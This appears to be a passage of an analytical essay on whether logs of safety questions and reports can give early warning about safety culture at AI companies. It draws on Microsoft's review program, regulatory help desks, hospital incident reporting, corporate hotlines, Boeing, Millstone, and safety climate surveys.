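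Custom work is another likely cause of the increase. Microsoft invested more in the staff who build AI systems for particular customers, and they submitted about 30% of the cases in 2025–26, or roughly 135. The other 315 or so are close to the total for 2023. Custom work would explain nearly all of the increase if the 2023 total included none, but Microsoft hasn't separated out the custom cases for that year.

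The duty to report has changed little, since the criteria in the 2024 and 2026 reports are almost the same, but the reporting process has changed. In 2024, Microsoft launched a central tool for its responsible AI paperwork, and it later added automatic sorting to its reviews of generative AI. Employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. This could have increased submissions to the Sensitive Uses program by catching projects whose busy teams would have overlooked the criteria, or reduced them by sending borderline projects elsewhere.

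A better safety culture may also have contributed, but Microsoft has published nothing that isolates its effect. In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, 99% of employees had completed the company's ethics course, which covers responsible AI. Because that training figure stays near its maximum, it can't explain a rise or reveal a decline.

The most important missing figure is the number of projects that met the criteria, whether or not anyone submitted them. Suppose 500 projects qualified in 2023 and teams submitted 300 of them, a compliance rate of 60%. If 900 qualified in 2025–26 and teams submitted 450, submissions rose by half but compliance fell to 50%. If only 600 qualified in 2025–26, the same 450 submissions would mean compliance rose to 75%.

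The nearly 2,500 product reviews can't serve as the missing denominator, which would be something like every project the company started. They cover only generative AI, and Microsoft doesn't say how many of them also went through Sensitive Uses review. The two counts also can't show what share of requests concern safety, because every request in both is for a review of AI risks.

Microsoft could estimate the number of missed cases by having reviewers check a random sample of unsubmitted projects against the criteria. If there were 5,000 unsubmitted projects and 3 of 100 sampled should have gone to review, the estimate would be about 150 missed cases, with a wide margin of error because the sample is small. Repeating the check every year would show whether teams were getting better at recognizing risky work.

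Another useful measure would be how often teams submit projects that turn out not to need review. Mandatory reports are weak evidence of willingness to ask, because staff have to make them. When an engineer is unsure whether the rule applies, asking anyway is close to what the nuclear industry means by a questioning attitude. If these unnecessary submissions fell sharply without new training or guidance, people might have stopped asking when in doubt.

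Knowing when teams ask for review would also help. The developers of Copilot for Security, a tool for defending computer networks, submitted their project for review early in its development, when they could still change the design. Microsoft gives no figures on how many teams submit early and how many wait until just before release.

### Early warning about technology

Microsoft itself uses the cases mainly to learn which new technologies need rules. In 2023, reviewers noticed that chatbots could make unfounded statements about individuals when a question went beyond the data they were supposed to rely on. A chatbot meant to explain workplace benefits, for example, might answer a question about an employee's performance. The reviewers could then tell other product teams how to prevent this, for instance by isolating private data.

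In 2024, the team noticed more cases involving agents and drafted early guidance on agentic AI, audio systems and image editing before the company had formal policies on them. By 2025–26, agents accounted for over 30% of cases, if the more common version of that figure is correct. The log therefore seems to have helped the company prepare before agent cases became much more common. In 2026, Microsoft called the program an "early indicator" for technologies that may fall into high-impact categories.

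Review teams can make good use of a question log to detect shifts in the mix of products. This avoids most of the problems with using the same log to measure culture, where those shifts would distort the results. Reviewers who see ten teams asking about agents don't need to know whether the teams are conscientious or simply obeying a rule.

The evidence comes from Microsoft's own account. The reviewers also talked to researchers and product strategists, who presumably knew the company planned to build agents, so the cases may have added detail about particular risks more than advance notice that agents were coming.

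### Public help desks for AI developers

Regulators also run help desks, which companies without a review team may use. In April 2024, four British regulators that work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) opened the AI and Digital Hub as a year-long pilot. They cover competition, data protection, communications and financial services. The hub gave free advice to businesses whose products raised questions for at least two of the regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) describes the pilot.

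The hub received 30 applications, mostly about AI and mostly from small businesses. Nine applicants got full answers and 11 got partial help. The other ten didn't meet the entry criteria or couldn't proceed for reasons such as losing contact with the hub. Accepted applicants waited 93 to 169 days, although the target was eight weeks.

Thirty applications are too few to show a trend in what businesses worry about, and the number depended heavily on advertising. Few businesses knew about the hub at first, and applications rose noticeably after the regulators hired a marketing agency and improved the website. The increase is therefore not good evidence of a growing interest in compliance.

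The delays probably affected the questions as well. A company that plans to launch in six weeks has little reason to ask a question that will take three months to answer. Similarly, if an internal review team loses staff and replies more slowly, engineers may stop consulting it. The fall in requests would then be a sign of a problem with the company's priorities, even if the engineers cared about safety as much as ever. A company that tracks requests should therefore record how long each answer took.

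Some applicants knew too little about the regulations to know what to ask, the problem Miyake and Norman described. The hub's staff responded by publishing a sample question and helping applicants refine their own. This made the advice more useful, but it also meant the final wording came partly from the regulators. Researchers who want to study what businesses understood would need the first draft of each question.

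The DRCF commissioned an independent evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a consultancy. Businesses told the evaluators the advice had saved time and money and improved their understanding of the rules. One said it would otherwise have launched in Britain without knowing the requirements. The evaluators relied on interviews, documents and feedback, so they could show that businesses found the advice helpful, but not that their products became safer. The regulators then planned a new service that would begin with questions about agentic AI (Hersey, 2025, *UK plans improved hub for AI regulation advice following pilot*).

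The European Union opened a broader service in 2025, described in the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*. People can use an online form to send questions about the EU's AI Act to a team of experts who work with the EU's AI Office. An early assessment by the law firm RPC, *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, noted that the service's reliability and speed were still untested.

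The European Commission based its *Frequently Asked Questions* partly on questions from its webinars and partly on submissions from companies and others. Such a list helps people who need answers, but it is a poor record of what they asked. Editors combine similar questions into one entry, so readers can't tell which questions are common or whether one has become more common. A company that keeps only a list of standard answers loses the same information.

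### Teams that don't ask

The people who most need a review may be the least likely to request one. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organization that was trying to spread responsible AI (RAI) practices among its staff. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions, and interviewed two people from the governance team and three data scientists.

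The governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching, and the data scientists largely ignored them. One data scientist filled in the parts of a design template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organization made her. Another team completed the templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

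Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate responsible AI with bias by race or gender. When a project seemed to involve neither, staff dismissed the whole subject, including privacy and safety. They thought they had nothing to ask about and, as far as the researchers could tell, were not afraid to ask.

The study covered a single organization, and the researchers saw only meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed informal conversations about risk. But it suggests two ways a request log could mislead. If requests are voluntary, most may come from the few people who already care, and the log will look healthy as long as those people stay. If the organization makes requests compulsory, the number will jump, but many may be like the templates that one team filled in afterwards.

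The researchers then tested a way to interest people who were not already enthusiasts. They used a language model to write short, surprising stories about serious harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, a maintenance system learns that few people use a building's accessible elevator and delays its repairs, until the elevator traps a disabled employee for hours.

In an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. So at least some people who seem indifferent can think of risks once the risks are made concrete. A company that ran this exercise might well see a burst of questions afterwards. Nahar and colleagues caution that a lasting change of attitude could take years to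 observe. If the burst faded within a month, that would suggest that people had responded to the exercise without changing their habits.

### More awareness, but still low priority

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and three also worked on the study by Nahar and colleagues.

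Research has found that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI. In studies published up to 2022, many developers did not consider subjects such as fairness relevant to their work. In later studies, even people without formal responsibility for these subjects could explain why they mattered. Most of these comparisons involve different people in different years, but the researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

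Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, both early and late, reported that companies gave this work low priority compared with other AI development. This is a reason not to infer too much about safety culture from questions, because awareness of a risk can lead more people to ask about it while managers still put meeting the launch date ahead of getting an answer.

Companies have also made responsible AI a formal job instead of volunteer work. In the early studies, some developers checked for bias through what one study called "water cooler conversations". Later studies describe specialist roles, standard procedures and regular documentation. This change will probably make a company's log of requests grow, partly through a composition effect, as people file tickets for questions they used to ask informally.

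The growth in requests may later reverse for a good reason, because some developers now routinely test for fairness themselves. But Deng and colleagues also cite studies in which practitioners misread the results of such tests, or ran every available fairness measure without understanding what each one meant. These practitioners might also stop asking for help, out of misplaced confidence. A reviewer would need to check the teams' tests as well as the number of requests to tell these cases apart.

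### What a direct test would require

None of this evidence directly tests whether changes in requests to a review team come before changes in safety at an AI company. Microsoft's published totals are too coarse, and interviews can show why people ask questions but not whether those questions predict later failures. Among the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Their review also excluded case studies without human participants, so it would probably have excluded a study based only on company records.

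A company could run the test itself if it kept dated requests for each team and could link them to later problems, such as failed pre-launch checks. Simply comparing products whose teams consulted reviewers with products whose teams didn't would probably give the wrong answer, because companies send their riskiest products to review. Suppose 8% of high-risk products would cause a serious problem without a review and 4% would with one, while 1% of ordinary products would. Reviewed products would then cause serious problems four times as often as the others, even though review had halved their risk.

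Comparing each team with its own past would be better. An analyst could forecast a team's failed checks from its earlier failures, its staffing and the riskiness of its products, then test whether adding recent changes in the team's requests improves the forecast. The analyst would have to make these forecasts before the results were known, to avoid chance matches like those in Google Flu Trends.

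Even Microsoft might not have enough Sensitive Uses submissions to track changes team by team using those alone. If 100 teams shared 450 submissions evenly, each would make four or five a year, and a drop from five to two could easily be chance. The nearly 2,500 product reviews would provide more data. Smaller questions to help desks would provide even more, though each question would probably reveal less.

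## What reporting channels in hospitals, aviation and nuclear power show

Hospitals, aircraft makers and nuclear plants were collecting safety reports from their staff long before AI companies had review teams. An increase in reports could mean that staff trust the channel more, or that more is going wrong. The head of an AI review team faces the same ambiguity when the number of questions doubles.

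### Better-led units with more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined Harvard researchers studying medication errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but found the opposite. She published the result in 1996, three years before her paper on psychological safety. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes the study in detail.

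The study covered eight randomly selected units in two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts and visiting the units every day, and staff could also send them confidential written reports. The error rates they detected ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit.

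Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Correlations were similar for how well the manager set direction (0.74), relationships within the unit (0.74) and members' own ratings of the unit's performance (0.76). The association became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for severity of illness, so it wasn't simply due to better-led units having sicker patients. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them on how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

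Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Her most useful evidence comes from separating errors by how the investigators learned of them:

| How investigators learned of the error | Correlation with coaching | Correlation with direction setting |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports only | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Chart review as well | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Good leadership was strongly associated with errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them, but much more weakly with errors that an investigator could find in a chart. Finding errors in a chart depends less on whether a nurse fears the manager.

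But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with detected errors at 0.55, which was not statistically significant.

Edmondson also couldn't tell how many errors each unit really made. The number of reports depends on two things:

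reports = events × share of events that staff report

Suppose one unit makes 40 errors and reports 10% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 60%. The first files 4 reports and the second files 12. Based on the counts alone, the second unit would look three times as dangerous, even though it makes half as many errors.

Separating the two requires another way of finding events, such as the investigators' chart reviews. An AI company could do the same by auditing a sample of its projects each year. If staff had already asked about 5 of the 20 problems that auditors found one year and 12 of 20 the next, the estimated share of problems that staff raise would have risen from 25% to 60%. Both estimates would probably be too high, because auditors and staff tend to notice the same obvious problems, but the increase would still be informative.

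In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, by contrast, Vogus and Sutcliffe developed a survey of safety habits in hospital nursing units and treated fewer reported errors as evidence that these habits make patients safer. That interpretation works only if every unit reports about the same share of its errors, which Edmondson's results call into question.

In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson also describes willingness to report as a characteristic of a small work group, typically of 4 to 20 people, rather than of a whole organization. Two wards in the same hospital can differ widely, and senior managers often don't know which wards are more willing to report. Figures that leave out small groups to protect privacy would hide such differences.

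### Six million reports from English hospitals

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) tested the relationship between reporting and safety on a far larger scale. It compared 18 months of incident reports from every acute hospital in England with other information about those hospitals. The reports came from the National Reporting and Learning System, which the National Health Service (NHS) set up in 2003 so that staff could report incidents that harmed a patient or could have done so. Hospitals with higher reporting rates did better on the safety culture questions in the NHS staff survey and had better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handles negligence claims. But reporting rates had no apparent association with death rates.

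The National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), which ran the system, told hospitals that organizations with high and consistent reporting were more likely to show other features of a stronger safety culture (NPSA, 2009). It began publishing each hospital trust's figures in March 2009.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, later studied almost 5.9 million reports from 148 trusts. They compared each trust's 2011 reporting rate with its characteristics. The typical trust filed about 6 reports per 100 admissions.

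Again, reporting rates had some relationship with staff attitudes but none with death rates. Their correlation with a death index that allows for how ill patients were was -0.01. Reporting rates were higher where staff said the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20). They were lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (-0.18). The share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month had no significant association with the reporting rate (0.09). So reporting seems to depend a little more on how the trust treats reports than on how many incidents staff see.

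The two research teams therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to use them. Hutchinson and colleagues emphasized that higher reporting goes with a more positive culture. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety at all. Their caution seems right, because a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts, so ranking hospitals by reporting rate would mostly reflect other differences between them.

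According to Howell and colleagues, Hutchinson's team attributed the lack of a link between reporting and poor outcomes to low reporting, but there was still no link after reporting had grown enormously. The death index may partly explain this. Howell and colleagues cite research showing that the index is only weakly associated with the proportion of deaths that doctors could have avoided, so better reporting could prevent some deaths without visibly changing the index.

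Their tables don't support their statement that trusts with more reports faced fewer negligence claims, as the association was not significant in either analysis (p = 0.12 and p = 0.49). Trusts with more claims did report more incidents that caused harm (p = 0.01). This makes sense if serious harm is hard to leave unreported. The number of harm reports would then partly reflect how much harm occurs, while reports of near misses would depend more on willingness to report. An AI company could make the same distinction by counting questions like "Our chatbot gave someone's address to a stranger, what do we do?" separately from questions like "Could our chatbot give someone's address to a stranger?"

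Trends in the system's reports can also be misleading. Staff filed fewer than 67,000 reports from 2003 to 2005, and nearly 1.1 million in a single year a decade later, mainly because more hospitals and staff started using the system. Even then, many incidents were probably missing. When Sari and colleagues read patients' case notes in 2007, they found that the system had captured only about 5% of the errors that caused harm. At that rate, reports of harmful errors would double if staff reported one in ten instead of one in twenty, even if the number of patients harmed stayed the same.

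Smaller problems reach managers even less often. Researchers who watched 26 nurses in nine hospitals found that each ran into almost one obstacle an hour, such as a missing drug or piece of equipment. In 93% of cases, the nurses found a workaround and told no one who could fix the cause. The hospitals were well regarded, and the nurses were experienced and dedicated. But they thought it was weak to seek help and rude to bother busy colleagues, and many software engineers might say the same.

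### Company hotlines and later lawsuits

The hospital studies compare reports and outcomes from roughly the same period, so none of them shows whether reports change before outcomes do. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two business school professors, came closer to testing this in a study of company hotlines. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), covers more than 900 public companies, and the full study followed in 2020. They measured how actively each company used its internal reporting system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with later lawsuits.

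Companies that used their systems more had fewer lawsuits afterwards. For an increase of one standard deviation in use (roughly the difference between an average company and one busier than five in six), the differences were:

| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total paid in settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Companies with more internal reports also tended to receive fewer government fines, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that more employees went to regulators at companies with busier hotlines.

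This is the best evidence that more traffic can be a good sign. If reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more of them should have faced more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers deal with problems before they get to court. But good management could explain at least part of the result, by leading to both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Companies with weak corporate governance were less likely to use their systems actively, and more profitable companies used them more.

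The association is also too small to help one company judge its own hotline, since it would mean having about 48 pending lawsuits instead of 50. And the reports cover many subjects besides workplace safety, including harassment and theft.

A hotline can also falsely reassure managers. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that such systems may give a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. The paper describes a laboratory experiment that tested what happens when punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice.

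### The nearest thing to a count of questions

Stubben and Welch got their data from NAVEX, which sells hotline services and software to companies. NAVEX also publishes the closest thing to an industry-wide count of questions, because it separates inquiries from allegations. An inquiry is a request for information or guidance, such as "May I accept this gift from a supplier?", and an allegation is a claim that somebody has done something wrong.

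NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. Inquiries made up 8% of them (about 190,000), and the other 92% were allegations. NAVEX reported the same split the year before, although the total number of reports has since grown by 10%, from 2.15 million.

The median organization received 1.65 reports of all kinds per 100 employees, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. If 8% of those were inquiries, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about seven inquiries a year, and by chance it could easily get three one year and eleven the next. Most would not concern product safety, since "product quality and safety" accounted for only 0.7% of all reports. People evidently take few everyday safety questions to ethics hotlines, and a help desk would collect far more of them.

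NAVEX sells reporting systems and tailored benchmarks, so it benefits if customers see a busy hotline as healthy and want to compare theirs with other companies'. But it concedes that there are no "right" outcomes in benchmarking data, and that a result far from the median in either direction is a reason to look more closely.

NAVEX's method also raises the benchmark, because it leaves out any organization that received fewer than ten reports in the year, which removes many with low reporting rates. A company with 500 employees, for example, is included only if it received at least 2 reports per 100 employees. This probably helps explain why the median for organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees was 3.27, about twice the overall figure.

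The number of reports depends even more on what an organization counts. Organizations that recorded concerns from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that recorded only hotline calls and web forms. A company that started recording conversations with managers could therefore see its reports double even if employees raised no more concerns than before.

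Laws and national habits also affect how many reports organizations receive. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the median in Europe rose from 0.53 to 0.63 reports per 100 employees between 2022 and 2023. NAVEX suggested that the cause might be a European Union directive requiring many organizations to have internal reporting channels. Organizations in Japan also receive about 0.63, which could reflect fewer problems or more reluctance to raise them. An AI company with offices in Tokyo and San Francisco should therefore compare each office with its own past rather than with the other.

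### Boeing's reports came after the accident

Submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel, rose about sixfold after a cabin panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. In Koenig's April 2024 news story, *Boeing fights off fresh whistleblower allegations*, the company said that employee reports had "exploded" and that this was what it wanted. But in FOX Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (2024), a spokesperson attributed the increase to the extra promotion of Speak Up after the accident.

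Reports to the outside regulator rose much faster. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing between January 5 and the end of May 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is an increase from about one a month to about 26. Some people may have gone to the FAA because they didn't trust Speak Up, and others because the accident was in the news and the FAA was investigating it. Either way, a company that looked only at its own channel would have missed the larger change.

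Like the Speak Up surge, these reports came too late to warn of the accident. The expert panel that reported to the FAA in February 2024 had started work in early 2023. Besides the disconnect between senior managers and other employees, it found that interviewees doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication and protected them from retaliation. So there was evidence of distrust before the accident, but the panel got much of it by asking people what they thought of the reporting systems.

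Boeing then changed its reporting system in ways that suggest what some of the problems had been. According to Boeing, a new protocol ensures that a report never goes to the direct manager of the person who made it, and employees can now follow their report's progress on a private dashboard. An engineer who thinks her own manager may see a concern has good reason not to report it, and a count of reports would then miss that concern.

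A survey gave no clear warning either. Every year, an outside company asks the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA whether anyone has interfered with that work. The share who perceived interference fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. The first drop came before the accident. But the panel blew out because the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold it in place, and these employees mostly approve designs and paperwork. The survey may have been accurate about their part of the company.

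Boeing's public account of Speak Up, like Microsoft's account of its review program, gives a total without the details needed to interpret it. It omits how many reports were anonymous, how many turned out to be correct, and how many different people made them.

### Millstone's came before

Workers at the Millstone nuclear plant raised concerns years before its reactors were shut down. In an October 1996 order, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, noted that employees had raised a high volume of concerns and allegations since the late 1980s. Some were about plant safety and others about harassment of people who had raised concerns. In 1992 an engineer, George Galatis, told his managers that the plant was moving all of a reactor's fuel into its storage pool at once, which he believed its license did not allow. He went to the NRC after failing to get the matter resolved internally. By the spring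 of 1996, all three reactors were out of service and needed the NRC's approval to restart.

Unlike NAVEX with hotline reports, the NRC treats a high volume of allegations as a possible warning sign. It accepts allegations directly from workers and looks for plants where an unusually large number come from people on site, because this may mean that they don't feel free to raise concerns with their employer.

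These interpretations are compatible because the reports go to different places. A worker who tells a supervisor about a problem shows some trust that the supervisor will deal with it. Plants also run employee concerns programs for workers who would rather not go to their supervisor, and a worker who goes to the NRC has often lost faith in both. Suppose a plant's workers raise 100 concerns one year, 90 inside the plant and 10 with the NRC. If the figures the next year are 70 and 30, the total alone would not show that concerns raised with the NRC had tripled.

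Millstone is a single case, known because it went so badly. Other plants may have had many allegations and no serious trouble, and one determined group of workers can account for a large share of a plant's allegations. Millstone does show that concerns can reach a regulator long before a failure becomes undeniable, though getting someone to act on them was harder there.

### What the reports contain

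Report totals are ambiguous, so it makes sense to look at the characteristics of the reports themselves. The evidence on these characteristics is weaker, because most of it comes from hotline vendors and nobody has tested whether changes in them come before failures.

Anonymity is the most obvious sign of fear. In NAVEX's data for 2025, 55% of reports at the median organization were anonymous. Law Debenture's *The Safecall 2026 Whistleblowing Benchmark Report* (2026) puts the figure at 56% for Safecall, a competing service. Offering anonymity is sensible, and English hospitals that kept reports confidential received slightly more of them. But if more people choose anonymity than before, they may have become more afraid.

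The share of anonymous reports may also rise just because people switch channels. The median share was 71% on the web, 50% by telephone and 3% for other routes, such as conversations with managers. At those rates, a company that gets half its reports through the web and half in person will find that about 37% are anonymous. If the web's share rises to three quarters, the figure becomes 54%, even if nobody is more frightened. Managers should therefore compare anonymity within each channel, and preferably within each subject, because people are far more likely to withhold their names when reporting harassment (41% of reports) than a data privacy problem (8%).

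The share of inquiries could, in principle, be the best source of early warning. An allegation concerns something that has probably already happened, while many inquiries come from people who are still deciding what to do. If inquiries fell while allegations held steady, people might have stopped checking before they acted. But they might instead have found answers on a new policy page or asked a chatbot, and those explanations would have to be ruled out. The lawsuit study doesn't show whether the share of inquiries gives early warning, because its results are for overall hotline use.

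A company could have a high share of substantiated allegations because people speak up only when they have proof. NAVEX generally considers a higher rate a good sign, and the median in its data was 44% in 2025. But the rate can fall while a company learns of more real problems. Suppose staff make 10 allegations one year and investigators confirm 6, and the next year staff make 30 and investigators confirm 12. The rate falls from 60% to 40%, although the number of confirmed problems has doubled. For early warning, a company should want people to speak while they are still unsure, even if many of them turn out to be wrong.

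The substantiation rate also depends on the investigators. They substantiated 16% of retaliation allegations, the lowest rate of any category. Retaliation may be hard to prove, or companies may be reluctant to find that their managers punished someone for speaking up. Investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones, perhaps partly because they could ask named reporters follow-up questions.

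Repeat use of a reporting channel shows what people thought of the response. NAVEX measures a limited form of repeat use, the share of anonymous reporters who return to the system at least once to follow up on their report. The median rose from 26% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, still below the peak of 36% in 2019. A better interface can raise this figure, but so can slow investigations, because they give people more reason to check. The median time to close a case rose from 21 to 28 days over the same period.

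An internal help desk at an AI company could measure repeat use much better, because most of its questions come with a name. It could count how many of the people who asked a safety question in the past year asked another within six months, then compare those whose first question delayed a launch with those whose question didn't. Some engineers won't come back because they have no new doubts, but this should be about equally common in both groups if they do similar work. If the people whose questions caused a delay return half as often, they have probably learned that asking has bad consequences for them.

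## What safety climate surveys predict and what they miss

A company can also survey its engineers to find out whether they think asking questions has bad consequences. Researchers have compared safety climate surveys with accidents in dozens of workplaces, but nobody has done the same with AI companies' question logs. A log is worth keeping for early warning only if it predicts problems as well as a survey does, or gives managers information a survey can't.

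### How a survey produces a score

In most climate surveys, employees rate how far they agree with a list of statements. For *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014), employees of a multinational chemical company rated eight statements from 1 to 5, including "My supervisor insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable." A person's score is the average of their ratings, and a site's score is the average of its employees' scores.

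Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a much longer survey of US nuclear plants. They drew 110 statements from industry principles, earlier surveys and expert advice, then removed 50, for instance because many people had answered "do not know" or because two statements meant nearly the same thing. The remaining 60 fell into nine groups, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. Two of the statements were "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" and "My supervisor is usually available when I have a question or problem."

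A site's average means something only if people at the same site tend to agree. At the chemical company, differences between sites accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The averages were still fairly stable, because the company had 7,467 usable responses from 42 sites, or about 178 per site. A standard formula shows how much this depends on numbers:

reliability of a group's average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

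Here *n* is the number of people who answer and *r* is the share of variation that comes from differences between groups. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.70. With *r* at 0.02, that takes about 115 people, and a team of eight would reach only 0.14. Teams may well differ from each other more than whole sites do, which would raise reliability, but a survey is still an imprecise way to find one small team in trouble.

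### Climate and accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of 90 studies. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of -0.39 across 421 groups. The correlation between a person's view of the climate and their own accidents was only -0.14, across 27,639 people.

The result is probably stronger for groups because averaging cancels out personal quirks, and because a group has enough accidents to compare while most individuals have none. For the same reasons, counting questions by team is probably better than counting them by person.

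If safety climate and accident rates both followed a bell curve, a correlation of -0.39 would mean that about 63 of every 100 groups with a below-average climate had above-average accident rates, compared with 37 of every 100 groups with an above-average climate. That would help a company with hundreds of groups decide which to visit first, but it would be a poor basis for judging any one of them. The -0.39 figure is corrected for imprecise measurement. A manager reading real survey results doesn't have that correction, and without it the correlation is -0.34.

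Safety climate correlated more strongly with safe behaviour than with accidents. The correlation with safe behaviour was about 0.5 for both individuals and groups. Among groups, it was 0.59 for voluntary behaviour and 0.40 for following mandatory rules, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that the two differ. Christian and colleagues counted speaking up and whistleblowing as voluntary behaviour, so the results give some support to the idea that people ask questions more freely in a better climate.

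However, employees often rated both the safety climate and their own behaviour, and someone who wants to look good may exaggerate both. This is less of a problem for the group accident results, because 11 of the 13 came from medical or official records. Those 11 gave a correlation of -0.42 between safety climate and accidents.

### Sixty-three nuclear plants

Most safety climate research concerns injuries to workers, but an AI company mainly needs to know whether its products will harm other people. The nuclear study is a closer match because it also examined how safely the plants ran.

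In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people from each plant site to take the survey. They got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. They then compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. These are the correlations for seven of the measures, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant:

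| Measure | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | -0.37* | -0.27* |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider problems | -0.39* | -0.20 |
| Human error rate | -0.36* | -0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | -0.27* | -0.45* |
| Allegations to the NRC | -0.21 | -0.36* |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | -0.11 | -0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | -0.25 |

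Sites with higher scores generally did better. Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and the 11 measures in the two years, 13 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The average correlation for the overall score was similar in both years, at -0.26 in 2010 and -0.27 in 2011, so it doesn't clearly support Morrow and colleagues' view that the relationships were more consistent in the year of the survey than in the next.

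A correlation with next year's results may not be early warning. A plant that runs badly one year will often run badly the next, and its staff will know it, so the survey could predict the second year's results just by reflecting the first year's. The researchers didn't report whether the survey improved on a forecast from the 2010 results alone, and they cautioned that a single survey can't establish cause.

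The survey measured questioning attitude with statements such as "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety." Sites that scored higher on it had fewer allegations to the NRC, with correlations of -0.41 in the same year and -0.48 in the next. This is the most interesting result for question logs, because it means a good questioning attitude can go with fewer concerns in the regulator's records. It also fits what happened at Millstone.

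The nine groups of statements overlapped heavily, though. Questioning attitude correlated at 0.87 with the overall score, so it is hard to tell how much of the result reflects questioning in particular.

### Which comes first

Many studies that seem to show climate affecting injuries counted injuries that happened before the survey. Employees who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate the climate lower, so the injuries could have caused the low ratings. In 2009 Stephanie Payne and her co-workers argued that climate should be both a leading and a lagging indicator, since it both influences events and responds to them.

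A year later, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured injuries first. For groups, climate correlated -0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated -0.29 with later climate. They described the difference as very small, and with only 10 or 11 results on each side it could easily be chance. The -0.24 is the relevant figure for early warning, and it is much weaker than the -0.39 that Christian and colleagues found without separating the two directions. In the same sorting exercise as before, 58 of every 100 low-scoring groups would have above-average later injuries, compared with 50 by guessing.

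The evidence on individuals is far more lopsided. Beus and colleagues found 32 results in which the injuries came before the survey and just one, from 49 workers, in which they came after. A test of a question log should avoid this pattern, which is easy to repeat by accident because a company is most likely to start studying its questions after something has gone wrong.

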